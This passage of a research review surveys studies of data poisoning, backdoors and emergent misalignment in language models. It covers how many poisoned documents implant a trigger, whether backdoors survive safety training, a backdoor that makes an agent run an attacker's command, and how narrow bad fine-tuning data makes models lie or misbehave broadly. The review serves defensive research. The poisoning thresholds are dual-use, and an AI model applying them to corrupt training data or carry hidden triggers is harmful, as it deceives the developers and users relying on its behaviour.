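Momentum may be part of the explanation. Many training algorithms use it to spread the effect of each gradient over several later updates. Twenty poisoned examples and their matching refusals fill only one or two batches, so if they come at the end of a run, training stops before their gradients have had their full effect. This could make a few late examples weaker than the same examples placed early, but it wouldn't explain why late poisoning was harder with 10,000 clean examples than with 1,000. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is a reason to test whether dose and position interact, but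 it isn't good evidence that early examples are more powerful.

### How well backdoors survive later training

Souly and colleagues found that clean pretraining weakened Pythia's language-switching backdoor slowly. In one test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of clean training lowering the success rate by a similar amount. A high success rate right after poisoning was a poor guide to how long a backdoor would last. Three backdoors that started near 100% success, but came from different mixes of poisoned and clean batches, faded at different rates, and one that at first faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

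Training against the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues tested this with what they call simulated alignment, in which German answers stood in for harmful ones and the models were trained to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the backdoor's output, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely.

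More realistic post-training has had mixed results. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety.

| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
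| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring a false or biased comparison | No | Persisted |

The harmful-compliance backdoor may have failed because it was the one that safety training opposed most directly. The trigger still changed the models' responses, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of text, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. But according to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors added by fine-tuning could survive safety training, particularly in large models.

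Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller doses of the gibberish backdoor. It clearly persisted at 0.001% (one million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' threshold is in the same range, since 100 of their documents contained about 168,000 tokens and 250 contained 420,000. The agreement is only approximate, because Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured it before.

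### More complex behaviour

The count of 250 does not apply to every behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining could get a computer-operating model to run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then put them through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt.

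With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the more effective of two triggers worked on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. The largest model's rate had been 92% after supervised fine-tuning, so the later stages hardly changed it. Capability tests on ordinary prompts showed no sign of the backdoor. However, results varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle model. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more. At the same share, writing them differently lowered the largest model's rate from 93% to 3%.

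With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% at every model size. The table shows results after all post-training, with more poisoned documents and the less effective trigger.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
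| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The three runs with 50,000 documents had very different results, and the documents' share of the training data doesn't predict how those results ranked. With one run in each condition, much of the variation could be chance. The results show that this behaviour requires far more than 250 documents, but not whether the required number is constant.

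Document length makes the comparison with Souly and colleagues less direct. Judging by the shares, these documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. By token count, 2,500 of the shorter documents are the closest match to 250 of the longer ones. That dose produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts, so document length alone doesn't explain the difference. Producing the command is also a more complex behaviour than producing gibberish, and it had to survive post-training.

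### Larger models and faster learning

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The models trained for five epochs, so each was shown at most 100 distinct poisoned examples, five times each. Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same data, though the evidence for this was only suggestive for backdoors, and the Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite trend.

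Every dataset was the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It still helps explain the results in pretraining. If a larger model learns faster from each poisoned example, that could offset any dilution from the additional clean text it trains on. An attacker who can place only a fixed number of documents may then lose little or no influence as models and datasets grow.

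### Do the scaling exponents fit a near-constant count?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, propose that the damage from poisoning depends on its share, which seems to contradict the near-constant count. They measured how much poisoned pretraining raised a model's perplexity on clean text and found an approximate power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

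Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the clean text grows 20-fold, ε falls to about a twentieth of its original value. The damage would then fall by a factor of about 4.5 if a is 0.5, 20 if a is 1, and 400 if a is 2. Souly and colleagues found no comparable decline in backdoor success.

The results are compatible because Halder and colleagues measured general language quality and state that they did not measure backdoor success. A backdoor can work almost every time without affecting ordinary text, so their exponents neither confirm nor refute a near-constant count of poisoned examples.

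Their theory does suggest a reason why clean data dilutes some kinds of poison but not others. It uses a simplified prediction problem in which each training example provides information about one of many separate features. In the theory, a depends on how often extreme values occur in the data, described by a number q, and on how much data there is for each feature:

- With only a few examples per feature, a = q/(q + 2).
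- With abundant data for every feature, a = 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, these give 0.5 and 1. A single poisoned example can dominate a feature that has few clean examples, and in that case the share of poisoned examples mainly determines how many features are affected. If every feature has many clean examples, they outweigh the poisoned ones.

A rare trigger resembles a feature with no clean examples. Adding more web text doesn't dilute the poison if the trigger never occurs in that text. Applying this idea to backdoors goes beyond what Halder and colleagues proved, but it fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant.

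### From narrow triggers to refusals and honesty

The same reasoning suggests that a count of 250 should not carry over to refusals or honesty in general. Ordinary training data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, but it contains many examples of how to respond to harmful requests or factual questions. A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is:

k / (k + m + r)

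Here k is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean examples that show the opposite response in the same situation, and r is the model's initial resistance, measured in examples. Suppose k is 250 and r is 50. For a trigger that never appears in clean data, m is 0 and the result is 83%, however large the dataset. For harmful requests in general, m is the number of refusals, so the result is 45% with 250 refusals and 1% with 25,000.

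Some evidence supports this distinction. Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and colleagues in which a trait passed from one model to another without any trigger. The transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the training data came from a model without the trait. In the fine-tuning experiments on refusals, the share of refusals in the mix also appeared to affect over-refusal more than their number did. Share can matter for triggers too, at least in preference training. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr, who could not create a general-purpose backdoor by poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data.

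By contrast, Bowen and colleagues' experiments without triggers show that a small number of examples can weaken refusals when nothing in the new data reinforces them. The researchers added as many as 100 answers to harmful requests to a dataset of 5,000 examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately more harmful. The clean part of the dataset consisted of passages from books and contained no refusals to oppose the harmful answers, so m in the calculation above would be close to zero during fine-tuning.

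The closest evidence on honesty is Zhang and colleagues' test of false beliefs, which used 100 comparisons, half of them factual (such as whether Texas is larger than California) and half about products. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did on reworded questions with no trigger. But the researchers used a lot of poisoned text, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or at least a million tokens per comparison on average, and they tried no smaller amount. The test also covered only specific claims, so it doesn't show that a model would become less truthful on other subjects, worse at judging its own confidence or more willing to deceive.

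Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment could test the question directly if the researchers removed the trigger from the harmful examples and increased the number of refusals from hundreds to tens of thousands, while keeping the number of harmful examples fixed. If the compliance rate stayed the same, the near-constant count would apply to refusals in general. If the rate fell, a developer could protect a model by adding refusals, even without finding every harmful example in the data.

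## How much narrow bad data changes a model's general behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Unlike a backdoor, which causes bad behaviour only when a prompt contains its trigger, this effect needs no trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice.

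The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate (the share of responses that a judging model scores as misaligned) was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Emergent misalignment is also different from losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had begun to give harmful answers to harmless questions changed little on a standard test of harmful requests.

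*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposes one explanation. The researchers split GPT-4o's activations into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The most important feature is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such a character because this is an easy way to lower the loss on bad answers, and that the character then shows up on other subjects.

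*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the persona account. It reports that a model misbehaves more on test questions that are closer to the training data in its internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour.

### A few examples repeated many times

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested how many distinct examples are needed to make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which led to a misalignment rate of about 45%. Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) led to a similar or slightly higher rate, while training on 1% (59) had little effect.

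The smaller set could have failed because it had too little variety or because it gave the model too few updates. With 16 examples per update, one pass over 59 examples takes only four updates, compared with about 370 for the full set. The researchers therefore also repeated small sets until the number of updates matched, which took about 100 passes for 59 examples. Repeating the 59 most influential examples restored most of the full effect, while repeating the 59 least influential ones barely raised the misalignment rate.

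To find the influential examples, Paulo and colleagues estimated how training on each one would change the model's bad behaviour:

influence = −(gradient of the bad behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the example)

H is the Hessian of the training loss. The expression is positive when an update that lowers the loss on the example also makes bad answers to the test questions more likely. The researchers checked these estimates by retraining with a fifth of the data removed. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth made no difference. Each condition had 12 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

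Repetition can therefore replace variety, but only for some examples. One possible reason is that a model can lower its loss on a few repeated answers by memorising them, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A larger set is harder to memorise and more likely to include the influential examples. Researchers mostly don't know why those examples are influential. They tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence estimates. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer can't rely on one model's ranking to clean the data for another.

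### The share at which general misbehaviour appears

Real datasets mix good and bad answers. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000, so the number of bad examples rose with their share. General misbehaviour appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to have a mild effect. The researchers think code had less effect partly because their bad code came from a different process and because these models often answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned.

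The model had changed internally even when its measured misalignment rate was zero. With 5% bad data, the feature for dubious characters was already more active, though misbehaviour appeared in the tests only at a considerably higher percentage.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o, also with 6,000 examples, and found much higher thresholds. Bad answers about finance, health or law noticeably affected general behaviour only when they made up more than 75% of the data, and insecure code had no noticeable effect at any share. They conclude that 10% bad data causes a dramatic loss of safety, but their results on general behaviour don't support this.

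Honesty seems to decline with a much smaller share of bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. They then tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure, for example when told to reassure customers about a faulty product. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

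The results were noisier on a second test, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. Llama's deception rate was 26% with no bad data, 21% with 5%, 31% with 30% and 27% with 50%. These figures hardly show a threshold, though Hu and colleagues put Llama's at about 30%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also finds that 1% to 5% bad data is enough to cause substantial dishonesty.

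| Study | Model | Bad data | Share at which the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Finance, health or law | Above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | None found |
| Hu and colleagues (honesty under pressure) | Qwen2.5-7B | Medical advice | 1% |

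The low figure for honesty may be due as much to the test as to the model's behaviour. A prompt that pressures a model to lie can reveal a small change in its tendencies, while a message such as "hey I feel bored" does little to elicit misbehaviour.

### Count, share and the kind of clean data

Adding clean data affects emergent misalignment, though it hardly changes the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad answers in one of four fields, with and without an extra 5% of ordinary chat data. The number of bad answers was the same in both cases. The table gives misalignment rates on general questions and on questions from the field the model was trained on.

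| Bad data | General: bad data only | General: with 5% chat | Same field: bad data only | Same field: with 5% chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 51.7% |

About 270 ordinary conversations removed most of the general misbehaviour and left the narrow misbehaviour intact. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four fields. General misbehaviour fell further, to 0.8% for legal advice and 1.5% for medical advice, when the chat examples excluded refusals and were ones that misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does.

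The share of bad data doesn't explain the results by itself either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the misalignment rate on the usual questions stayed below 0.4%. Wang and colleagues had found some general misbehaviour in the same model at 75% insecure code, using a stricter definition of misalignment. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues' clean data was secure code, which contains no examples of how to behave in conversation.

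A simplified calculation shows how good chat answers can limit the effect of narrow bad data. Suppose the training data could come from either an assistant that behaves badly everywhere or one that behaves badly only when writing code. Both are equally likely to produce insecure code, so adding more of it doesn't change the odds, but good chat answers favour the second. If the first gives a good chat answer 60% of the time and the second does so 99% of the time, each good answer multiplies the odds of "bad everywhere" by 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. Twenty of them reduce those odds to about 0.005% of their original value. Real training is less efficient, since some general misbehaviour remained after 270 conversations in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment.

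Secure code weakens both explanations rather than separating them, because it shows that the assistant sometimes writes good code. A larger share of secure code may therefore be needed.

The calculation also predicts that bad behaviour will persist in situations that resemble the bad data, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it did. They asked their models the same general questions but added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like a coding task.

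| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, usual prompt | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In GPT-4o, more than quadrupling the share of bad data barely changed the rate under the code format. With that cue, the dose curve looks much more like that of a backdoor, where clean data without the trigger offers little protection. The chat data had in effect turned a general behaviour into a triggered one, much as the clean number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* helped a model link German to a cue.

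A topic can also trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who finds bad examples in a dataset should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble those examples as well as on the standard questions.

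### Longer training, more passes and larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code to separate emergent misalignment from the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two models became more misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

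The misbehaviour usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% of the task after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples. Its misalignment had not risen significantly by then. In five of the seven runs where the model eventually became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided this while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Every example was new to the model, so this experiment measures the effect of more examples and updates, not of repetition.

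Early stopping worked less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the general test, on average after learning 39% of the task. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. Medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm and safety. Early stopping can also hide a problem. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one.

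The 200-billion threshold seems specific to insecure code and to this test. Paulo and colleagues found that bad advice misaligned every model they tried, including some with only about a billion weights. Still, in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, both kinds of data affected larger models more. The correlation between size and effect was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that general misbehaviour usually rises as the loss on the bad data falls. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no schedule gave clearly better general behaviour than the others at the same loss. This is compatible with misbehaviour appearing only after the model has learned the task, because the loss can keep falling after the task score levels off as the model becomes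 more confident in answers it already gives.

There is less evidence on repeated passes over the same data. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that restricts changes to internal features linked to misbehaviour. It held for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained Gemma models for three epochs, compared with one for Qwen and Llama, because Gemma was more resistant. In both cases, the extra epochs added updates as well as repeats, so repetition may not have caused the difference.

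### Good data before or after the bad

Earlier good training does little to protect a model from the effects of narrow bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Safety training did help somewhat against reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on good financial advice first, but training it on bad advice afterwards still misaligned it. O'Brien found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining did not prevent the misalignment either.

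Bad examples in pretraining may make a model more vulnerable to misalignment when it is later fine-tuned. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model trained on artificial sequences. The "misaligned" answer was just the second of two valid answers. For a hard task, the more misaligned examples the pretraining data contained, the more widely the behaviour spread after fine-tuning. It's unclear whether this applies to harmful behaviour in large language models.

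Further training on good data can quickly reverse general misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after training on insecure code and gave it 35 updates of four good examples each. The misalignment rate fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. Askin and colleagues found that the good data usually doesn't need to match the bad data. They fine-tuned models on bad answers for one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (such as advice or summarising), then on good answers for another. In most cases, this brought general misbehaviour close to zero.

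Some of the fastest reversals may be largely due to answer length. In Rao and colleagues' first experiment, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and a second round of bad data then failed to misalign it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid reversal disappeared, and bad data could misalign the model again. This casts doubt on the figure of 40, though the other studies still support reversal with larger amounts of good data.

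Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 good conversations. With 10,000, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the usual questions and 0.41% under the code format, compared with 0% for the original model. About 38% of the examples across both stages were bad. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples instead, the rate under the code format was 22.3% even with only 20% bad examples. The amounts of training may not match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that good data removes far more of the triggered behaviour when it comes last.

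A model can stop giving bad answers to ordinary questions after a little further training and still show effects of the earlier training. GPT-4o realigned with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than GPT-4o realigned with secure code, and on a broader set of tests some misbehaviour remained above its original level after 180 updates. Good behaviour restored this way can also be lost again, as in Rao and colleagues' experiment with matched answer lengths.
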